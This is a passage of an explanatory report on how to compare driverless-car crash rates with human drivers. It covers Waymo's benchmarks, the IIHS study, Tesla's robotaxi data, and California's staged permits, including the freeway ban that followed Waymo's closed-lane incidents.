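Tests and drills can expose faults, but it takes a crash record to show how often a fleet hurts people on real roads. To compare that record with human drivers' crashes, the figures for both must measure the same thing. Waymo is the only American company that regularly publishes the mileage needed for this comparison, so nearly all the evidence concerns its cars.

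### Building a fair comparison

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. The human benchmark is the crash rate for people driving in the same area on the same types of road, and it takes some care to calculate.

Some streets are more dangerous than others. City centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, and taxis spend more of their time there. Waymo therefore divides each area into small cells and averages the human crash rates according to where its own cars drive:

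benchmark = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Each *r* is the human crash rate in one cell, and each *w* is the share of Waymo's miles driven in that cell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere. If they drive 20% of their miles downtown, their average is 3.2. A taxi fleet that drives 70% of its miles downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 6.2. If the fleet had 4 crashes per million miles, it would look worse than human drivers against the 3.2 average but better against the 6.2 benchmark.

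The comparison must also define a crash the same way for human drivers and driverless cars. Until June 2025, federal rules made companies with driverless cars report almost any contact, while police databases contain only crashes that somebody reported. In 41% of the vehicle collisions Waymo has reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Waymo's main comparison therefore covers only crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, which are easier to identify in both sets of data.

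Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles is a common mistake. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles between them, but each has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that goes 100 miles and then collides with a stranger has done as well as either of them, yet it would look twice as bad compared with "one crash in 200 miles". A fair benchmark therefore uses the rate of crashed vehicles, which was 3.3 per million miles in police-reported crashes across the United States in 2022, rather than the rate of crashes, which was 1.9 per million miles.

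Finally, people don't report every crash. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It doesn't adjust the figures for airbag or serious-injury crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, and the company has kept updating the results.

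### Waymo's figures to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023. The company also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag went off, 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The counts include every crash in which something touched a Waymo, whoever was at fault, unless the Waymo was legally parked.

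| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate varies little from city to city, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Most of the variation in the last column therefore comes from the benchmark, which makes it the first place to look for an error. Without the 32% correction, Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Even if the human rate everywhere were as low as the Phoenix benchmark, the lowest in the table, Waymo would have 66% fewer.

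The cars do best at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against 404 expected from human drivers. The reduction is smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison using a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal reports on automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports on one crash, so the researchers removed the repeats, which left 977 incidents. They then cut these to 736 by dropping about a quarter, in which the car was off public roads, a person was driving, or the incident didn't amount to a crash.

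The researchers then read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's exposed sensors. This accounts for both reporting rules and human under-reporting, without assuming how many crashes people don't report. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, and counted the maybes against the cars. Sixty-four of the 159 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

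The human figures came from police crash records for the urban areas where Waymo operated. The researchers excluded interstates and freeways from both the crash and mileage counts. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles, and people about 222 billion.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
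| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. The Austin result is based on two crashes, so it is almost worthless as evidence.

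The overall human rate depends heavily on Los Angeles and Phoenix, where people drive most of the miles in the study. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles instead makes hardly any difference. It gives 192 expected crashes, so Waymo's 64 would be 67% fewer.

A more serious worry is that the companies wrote the descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the same kind of report and checked the results against the boxes companies tick on the form. In 46% of the crashes where the form named a police agency, the model classified the crash as one where nobody would have called the police, and the description didn't mention the police. Teoh and colleagues may also have excluded some crashes that belonged in their count.

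The researchers excluded 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor. Waymo would match the human rate only if they were wrong about 128 of these, or 42%. Across all companies, the forms mentioned police involvement in only 16% of the excluded crashes. Adding back 16% of Waymo's excluded crashes would raise its total from 64 to about 113, which is still 41% below the 192 expected of human drivers.

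### Why San Francisco looks so different

The institute found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer there. The comparison below, with all rates per million miles, shows where the gap comes from.

| Comparison for San Francisco | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all crashes worth reporting | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| IIHS, injury crashes only | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
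| Waymo, injury crashes, no correction for unreported ones | 0.67 | 4.56 | −85% |
| Waymo, injury crashes, as published | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

Much of the gap disappears when both sources count the same kind of crash. The 35% includes crashes that only damaged property, and police around San Francisco seem to record relatively few of those. In the institute's data, 53% of human crashes in the region injured someone, compared with 29% in the Phoenix area, where the reporting threshold is also lower. If minor human crashes are missing from the records, human drivers look safer than they are. Streetsblog SF (2026) also suggested that the weak San Francisco result might reflect inconsistent reporting to police.

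Geography probably explains most of the rest. The institute compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, but during the study the cars kept roughly to the city. Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the dense streets its cars use. Even before any correction for unreported crashes, that benchmark is 3.6 times the institute's regional rate, though the two also cover different years.

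The regional figure has another weakness. The official estimate of miles driven around San Francisco rose by 29% between 2023 and 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect was a data error or a change in reporting. Overestimating the miles people drove would make the human crash rate too low. If the human rate were based only on 2022 and 2023, Waymo's reduction would be 41% instead of 35%. The 35% figure is also uncertain because 25 crashes are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 4% to 58%.

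Waymo's benchmark is better suited to estimating how people would drive on the streets its cars use, but it relies on estimates of traffic in small areas and on a national correction that may not fit San Francisco. The pairing of figures least favourable to Waymo compares its own figure for its injury crashes, 0.67, with the institute's regional human rate, 1.27, and still gives Waymo 47% fewer. The cars very probably injure people less often than human drivers do in San Francisco, but the reduction could be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths.

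### Insurance claims, and who hit whom

Insurance claims can include crashes that nobody reported to the police. They also reflect responsibility, because people make a liability claim when they think the other driver owes them for damage or injury. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with its data on human drivers. It found that Waymo had nine claims for property damage, where human drivers would have had about 78 (88% fewer), and two for injury, where human drivers would have had about 26 (92% fewer).

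The study also addresses the objection that the average human drives an old car. Compared with people driving cars from 2018 to 2021, many with automatic emergency braking, Waymo (2024) reported reductions of 86% and 90%. However, the study includes only two injury claims and covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven. Waymo may also deter weak claims better than an ordinary driver can, because it has video from every angle.

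Understanding AI looked at responsibility more directly, by reading Waymo's reports on the 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was stopped at a light or stop sign. In 12, someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in 12 more, someone ran into a moving one. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo. In the remaining four, including the one that injured a child in Santa Monica, responsibility was mixed or unclear.

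Waymo wrote these accounts, and their wording can affect how a language model classifies a crash. In Jang's study, the form showed 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle struck the other one, but the model identified only seven of them from the company's description. Jang therefore used the boxes on the form to study rear-end crashes. In fairly severe crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since each such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind.

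So many rear-end crashes could still point to a fault in the cars. A car that brakes for no reason will get hit, and the driver behind will usually be blamed. Understanding AI found a couple of crashes that looked like this. If needless braking were a large problem, Waymo's cars would be hit from behind more often per mile than human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that they were hit 40% less often, although with only 13 such crashes the true difference could be close to zero. Waymo's larger data set shows 48% fewer injuries in rear-end crashes, including those in which its car hit the one ahead.

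### Objections to the comparison

Both Waymo's figures and the institute's rely on mileage that Waymo supplied. If the company had inflated it, every crash rate would look too low. But for its injury rate to match the human benchmark, Waymo would have to have driven fewer than 50 million miles, not the 271 million it reported. Its filings with California's regulator show 33.3 million driverless miles in that state in a single quarter. Waymo wrote those filings too, but it is legally required to make them accurate. A regular audit would establish whether the mileage is correct, at little cost.

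Critics object more often to the human average, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS* argues that beating such an average isn't very impressive, and that a robotaxi should be compared with human driving at its best. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on roads as they are now, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

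A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries should compare them with average drivers, because those are the drivers they would replace. Someone who wants to know whether the car drives as well as it should needs to compare it with a careful driver. If impaired and reckless drivers caused half of all human injury crashes while driving almost none of the miles, removing those crashes would cut the benchmark from 3.77 to about 1.9, and Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes. On the institute's broader measure, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 68% to 37%. This calculation is rather unfair to Waymo, because drunk drivers hit both careful people and Waymo's cars, and it removes those crashes only from the human side.

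A comparison with professional drivers would be even better. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there at the time. Waymo says there are no public data for making such a comparison across a wide range of crashes.

Empty cars make the injury figures for driverless cars look better, because nobody inside can get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved an empty car. In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars thus accounted for about 42% of the gap. As a rough check, raising Waymo's injury rate in the same proportion, from 0.67 to about 1.04, still leaves it 72% below the benchmark.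 Airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

Almost half of Waymo's miles in California in the summer of 2026 had no passenger. If that is typical, its cars drive about 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger, which means 1.29 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, including crashes when the car is empty. Taking a robotaxi still causes less risk than driving, but it may well cause more than walking or taking a bus.

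Taxis also work different hours from other cars. In the institute's data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human ones. The difference, which surprised Electrek because the cars' lidar and radar don't need light, may only mean that the cars do more of their driving at night. Nobody has published the miles by hour needed to check this. Waymo's *Do time of day and day of week matter* found that human crash rates on ordinary streets are highest at night and on weekends, with a peak between midnight and 4 a.m. A benchmark that ignores the time of day is therefore probably too strict for a fleet that works late.

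However, Waymo's cars may drive on easier streets than people do. In the institute's study, nearly half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Lower speeds make injuries milder, and the institute couldn't correct for this because it had no data on mileage by speed limit. Waymo's cell-by-cell benchmark corrects for it only to the extent that people in the same cells drive on similar streets.

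The data contain no appreciable snow, and the benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo replies that both sides of the comparison leave them out. That makes the comparison fair for dry city streets, but it provides no evidence about driving in a Denver blizzard or on a freeway at 65 mph. The comparison also excludes the crash in which a pickup fell from US 101 after a Waymo stopped in its lane, because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo. The police data leave out untouched vehicles too, but causing other people to collide is a particular danger with a car whose usual mistake is to stop in a bad place.

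David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". The objections reduce Waymo's advantage but don't eliminate it. On the kind of city streets Waymo has driven, the evidence favours people who judge a driver by its record.

### How certain the serious-injury figure is

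Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes is based on very few events. The company reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

Statisticians usually treat rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If a fleet's true rate would produce λ crashes on average over some distance, the probability of seeing exactly *k* is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

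With an average of 58 crashes, the chance of seeing 3 or fewer is less than one in a billion billion, so luck can't explain the difference. But a count of 3 is compatible with a range of true averages. If the true average were 8.8, the chance of seeing 3 or fewer would be 2.5%, and if it were 0.62, the chance of seeing 3 or more would also be 2.5%. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.62 to 8.8 crashes, which is between 85% and 99% fewer than 58.

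This interval accounts only for chance. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If ten such crashes later turned out to involve serious injuries, the total would be 13 and the reduction would be 78%.

More serious crashes have happened since June. On 26 July, a crash with a Waymo critically injured a driver in the Pico-Union district of Los Angeles. The headline of *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026) blamed the car, though police were still investigating. In September, also in Los Angeles, an SUV crossed an intersection at high speed on the wrong side of the road and hit a slowing Waymo head-on, according to Waymo's federal report (The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). In October in Atlanta, a speeding car struck an SUV and then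 a Waymo that had stopped for it, according to another report on The Machine Record.

If police class all three crashes as serious, Waymo's total will double to six. Two of the three happened in California between July and September. Waymo's own benchmarks imply that human drivers would have between 5 and 13 serious crashes over the distance it drove there in those months, depending on how the miles divide between Los Angeles and San Francisco.

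### Deaths

Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how much. If people die at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of a fleet driving *n* miles without a death at that same rate is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is lower, this chance has to be no more than 5%, which gives

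n = 3.0 / r

"Driving to Safety" uses an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate that low. The paper's abstract, which Schneier quotes, adds that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before release.

Waymo had driven almost exactly that distance by June 2026, but there had been deaths in crashes involving its driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues found none up to the end of 2024. Two are known from the period between then and May 2026:

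- In January 2025 in San Francisco, a speeding car ran into a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, among them an empty Waymo. A person in another vehicle died.
- In September 2025 in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where a passing car hit him and fled. The Arizona Daily Star found this to be the only death in the federal reports on Waymo from June 2025 to May 2026.

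In both cases another driver ran into the Waymo, so neither death is evidence that its software kills people. But the benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include these two. With two deaths, RAND's method requires 6.3 / *r* miles, or about 578 million. Even at 70 million miles a quarter with no further deaths, Waymo would not reach that total until August 2027.

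The institute's data allow a better comparison than that benchmark, which divides deaths by miles instead of counting the vehicles in fatal crashes. In the cities it studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes on ordinary streets over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, whereas Waymo was in two. When the average is six, there is a 6% chance of two or fewer, so the evidence somewhat favours Waymo but falls just short of RAND's standard.

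With two fatal crashes, Waymo would need to drive about 286 million miles to meet this benchmark. It passed that distance over the summer, so it now meets the benchmark if no one else has died. One more death would put it short of the benchmark again for a while, so the result is weak evidence. Waymo doesn't claim a lower death rate, and says it hasn't driven far enough to show one.

For someone worried about the software's own mistakes, the relevant number of deaths is zero. By the same formula, zero deaths is compatible with the software causing as many as 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the overall American death rate in RAND's calculation. The much stronger evidence on serious injuries makes such a rate unlikely, because the kinds of crash that kill people mostly also injure them. But a rare fault, such as one that sent cars onto railway lines, could kill people without first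 causing many injuries.

RAND's point about timing still holds. Waymo collected most of this evidence after it opened its service to the public, and pedestrians shared the road with its cars before there was enough data to judge how safe the cars were.

### When a past average may mislead

An average crash rate describes the cities, software and conditions in which it was measured. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It had none in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two, and cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. In a new city, the cars would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash before anyone could be 95% confident that their serious-crash rate there was below the human average. Injury crashes are more common, so less than a million miles without one would be enough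 to show the same for injury crashes.

So far Waymo's performance has held up well as it has expanded. In Austin, it went from 3% more crashes than human drivers in the institute's tiny 2024 sample to 84% fewer injury crashes by June 2026, though the two measures differ. Its overall reduction in injury crashes was 82% at the end of 2025 and the same after another six months of expansion. These results give reason to expect a decent record in the next warm city with wide streets, but snow and narrow streets would be a bigger change.

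Pooling years of driving can also hide a bad software release. If an update tripled the rate of injury crashes for 10 million miles before engineers noticed, Waymo's overall average would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles. An evaluator who examined those 10 million miles separately would find about 20 injury crashes instead of the usual 7. Waymo combines all its releases to get enough data, and argues that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown. It relies on its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that each new release is acceptable.

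Outsiders can do a version of this check with two published totals. For Phoenix, the Arizona Daily Star reports 68.6 million miles and 0.58 injury crashes per million miles through December 2025, and Waymo reports 92.1 million and 0.56 through June 2026. Between those dates, there were about 12 injury crashes in 23.5 million miles, or roughly 0.5 per million, so Waymo's driving in Phoenix was at least as safe in early 2026 as before.

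A fault that affects every car at once is harder to deal with statistically, because the Poisson calculation assumes that crashes happen independently. That is roughly true of human drivers, since one person's mistake doesn't make others repeat it. But Waymo's cars run much the same software, and a power cut or an earthquake could put hundreds of them into the same unfamiliar situation within minutes. If 1% of a fleet of 4,488 cars had an injury crash in one hour, those 45 crashes would equal a quarter of the total from all the years before, and no one could have predicted them from the earlier record.

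Waymo argues that its crash rates wouldn't be so low if its cars couldn't handle most of the challenges people face. The argument holds for common challenges, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, but is much weaker for rare ones. If some situation arose once every 50 million miles and always ended with an injury, it would so far have added about five crashes to a total of 182, too few to detect from the average. People who want cars to reason worry about exactly such situations, so a good average gives them only limited reassurance.

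### Tesla and the other companies

Waymo's record is not evidence about any other company's software. The institute counted 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report for Cruise and 64 for Waymo, but it could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because it didn't have Cruise's mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* describes the same problem with today's companies, which must report crashes but not miles. The institute wants NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place, and Waymo supports better reporting.

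In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The total passed a million miles by early September. "Notable" has no fixed meaning, but even if it meant that nobody was hurt, the July figure would prove little. At the rate in Waymo's average human benchmark, human drivers would have averaged 1.4 injury crashes over that distance, and about one time in four they would have had none.

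Tesla's longer record comes from cars with an employee on board who could step in. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* counted 14 crashes between June 2025 and January 2026, two of which caused minor injuries. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counted nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000 miles. She compared this with a rate for human drivers of one every 200,000 miles, adjusted for unreported crashes.

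Her comparison is probably too harsh, because companies have to report minor bumps that few drivers would report. If only 22% of Tesla's nine crashes were worth reporting, as the institute found for the industry before 2025, the rate would be about 4 per million miles, the same as for human drivers in its study. But NHTSA had raised its reporting threshold by the time Tesla's cars crashed, so the right share is probably higher. Tesla's cars may have crashed about as often as people or several times as often, and neither rate would be impressive with an employee watching.

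The software did not cause all of those crashes. Tesla used to withhold the details, but reports released since then show that a remote operator was driving in two of them, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In one, the operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence. An evaluator should still count both crashes against the service, since its remote operators are part of it.

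The newest reports are less encouraging than Tesla's announcement. Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service. A newsletter writer who calls himself Motorhead analysed the latest federal data in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) and concluded that crashes of Tesla's robotaxis were rising faster than the miles they drove. Without mileage for the same cars and months, neither finding gives a driverless crash rate that can be compared with Waymo's.

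Tesla has already driven far enough for a first comparison. About 800,000 driverless miles without an injury crash would show, with 95% confidence, an injury crash rate below Waymo's average human benchmark. To make that comparison, outsiders would need Tesla's driverless miles by month and city, and a full account of every crash during those miles.

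## Granting, narrowing and withdrawing permission to drive

A regulator deciding whether to let a car drive rarely has equally good evidence about everything the car will do. There may be strong crash data for city streets and none for freeways, or a company may say it has fixed a fault that tests exposed. The regulator can allow the car on some roads and not others, and change those limits as evidence comes in.

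### The safety case

A safety case is a company's argument that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), it has three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is material such as test results or field data, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Writers usually divide a large claim into smaller ones that they can test.

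Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, give an example about automated lorries whose operating domain excludes heavy snow. The main claim is that a lorry causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its domain, for example because snow begins to fall. Three smaller claims support it:

- The lorry correctly detects conditions such as heavy snow.
- It recognises that those conditions put it outside its domain.
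- It then carries out its fallback and reaches a safe stop.

Tests of snow detection would be evidence for the first claim, and trials of the fallback would be evidence for the third. In the example, the general template lacked the third claim, so the engineers had to add it. Without that claim, the argument would also have applied to a lorry that noticed the snow and drove on. Waymo's car made a similar mistake in San Antonio when it detected flood water, slowed down and kept going.

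Loba and colleagues warn that people who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. They cite an RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that people working on its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and a record like that can make people less careful about looking for faults.

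The argument also needs checking after launch. The lorry company could track how often its software fails to detect heavy snow, and investigate if the rate passes a set limit. It might then improve the sensors or narrow the domain. Loba and colleagues also allow the company to adjust the limit if the original assumptions were wrong. This is sometimes justified, but an outsider should look closely at any company that responds to a failed check by relaxing the limit.

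### Permission in stages

California adopted new rules in April 2026 that require a safety case. A company must test with a driver in the car, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each testing stage lasts at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The state's Public Utilities Commission also separates free rides from paid ones (CPUC, 2026). Waymo passed through the commission's stages between July 2019 and August 2023. According to a California State Assembly analysis, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver and only six have permits to test without one.

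The mileage requirement can detect only very dangerous systems. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A car with ten times that crash rate would still have a 15% chance of completing 50,000 driverless miles without an injury crash, since e^(−1.885) ≈ 0.15. The decision therefore depends much more on the safety case than on the mileage.

The law firm Covington says in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that the safety case must address at least 14 safety areas and that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) will assess its substance. The rules themselves, in the DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, call for a description of the case and the evidence. The DMV can request more information and consult outside experts. It will probably need to do both, because a summary can hide a weak test. It must be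 satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term that Covington notes the rules don't define.

A company must get an amended permit, update its safety case and complete at least 25,000 more test miles before its cars can drive on a new type of road, in a larger area, for longer hours or at a top speed more than 15 mph higher. A new software release does not trigger these requirements, even though Waymo's school bus fault began with one. The DMV could hardly review every update, but it could ask companies to notify it of changes to prediction or planning and to submit results from a standard set of tests.

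The department can also narrow a permit by limiting the number of cars, the area, the type of road, the weather or the hours, or by requiring a person in the car. If it finds an "imminent hazard", the restriction takes effect immediately. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

### Waymo on freeways

Waymo approached freeways in stages too. Its cars in Phoenix first used them with a safety driver, then began carrying employees without one in 2024, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. California approved freeway service in March 2024, but Waymo initially kept human drivers in its cars on Bay Area freeways. The following month, a driverless car reached a closed road in San Francisco and couldn't reroute, because its only other path was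 the freeway, which it couldn't use without a human driver. It pulled over among the cones, and five more Waymos got stuck there, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

On 12 November 2025, Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, starting with riders who had opted in to new features, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, said roadworks and police activity can be different on freeways and crashes there are more severe. The company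 therefore expected the kinds of situation that later caused trouble.

Waymo's approved domain in California had few limits. Its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) lists freeways, all speed limits, all hours and all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road. It also says Waymo may tighten these limits itself at any time.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix construction-zone incidents of April 2026, and again on 19 May, the day after seven of its cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area. Passenger Elliot Slade described a ride that month in which his car sped up near construction signs while police chased it, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

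Waymo says in its filing for the resulting recall, 26E035, that it began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Every car capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Two events drew the DMV's attention. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives the department's dates for them as 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. In the second, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo narrowed its freeway domain, but three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

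On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It announced the order on 17 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. On 19 November, the company filed recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents.

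In early December, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and California's order remained in force. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In effect, its freeway driving has returned to the first stage of testing.

To get the order lifted, Waymo must send the DMV data showing how it has corrected the problem. The department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The rules set no pass mark and don't require an independent test. The DMV could choose its own measure, such as how often cars enter the closures they encounter. To show with 95% confidence that this happens less than once in 1,000 closures, Waymo's cars would have to encounter about 3,000 varied closures without entering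 any.

### Did the limits work, or did the fix fail?

People who rely on the safety record can point out that the limits protected the public. Waymo and the DMV restricted the cars before anyone was hurt, and barred them only from the roads where the problem occurred. State rules allow the DMV to suspend vehicles whose driving system is under an open federal recall. Recall 26E086 covers the whole fleet, so the DMV could apparently have stopped Waymo's service entirely, but it left the cars on ordinary streets.

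People who want cars to reason can point to the June software. Waymo had designed it to recognise construction zones and give them proper priority, yet the cars entered closed lanes again. According to WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV said this happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". The highway patrol incident is an even better example for them, since people can work out what to do at their first rolling roadblock. Hogan notes that a car that gets past such a roadblock may drive onto a road that workers or police believe is closed.

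The update may still have helped. Waymo hasn't said how many closures its cars encountered before and after it, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate of mistakes fell. The recall's count also begins on 1 October, more than three months after the return to freeways. If the cars made no such mistakes over the summer, a later software release or a new kind of closure might explain the later ones. But the DMV didn't need an exact rate to see that the update hadn't made the cars reliable enough.

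Both interpretations can be correct, because the restrictions mattered most when the repair proved inadequate. But each restriction came late for road workers, after cars had entered places where people might be working. In the autumn, nearly six weeks passed between the first incident in the recall and California's order.

The lack of collisions does not show that the incidents were harmless. Even if each of the 11 closed-lane incidents had carried a 24% chance of a collision, there would have been about a 5% chance of none, since 0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05. This calculation assumes the incidents were independent, but incidents in which cars enter the same closure together are not, so the lack of collisions is even weaker evidence.

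These mistakes show that programming a car to respect lane closures is harder than it sounds, because cones, signs and vehicles can be arranged in countless ways. But closed lanes are a familiar hazard, and most of the mistakes do not prove that a car needs human-like reasoning. A car that could work out which lanes the workers meant to close would need fewer examples, though Waymo might become just as reliable through better recognition and simple precautions. Tests on layouts its engineers hadn't seen would show whether it had.

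The DMV acted on dangerous behaviour when no crash had occurred, and a crash count would have given it no reason to.

### What regulators require

The five systems below differ mainly in how much a company must prove before its cars carry the public.

| Rules | Before driverless service | After service begins | Main standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Staged permits, test miles and a safety case | Reports on crashes, mileage and stalled cars; power to restrict or suspend | No "unreasonable risk" |
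| US federal government | Company certifies that the vehicle meets equipment standards; no approval of the driving software | Crash reports, investigations and recalls | No unreasonable risk from a defect |
| UK, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | Authorisation of the vehicle and a licence for the operator | Monitoring and investigation; power to suspend or withdraw authorisation | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers |
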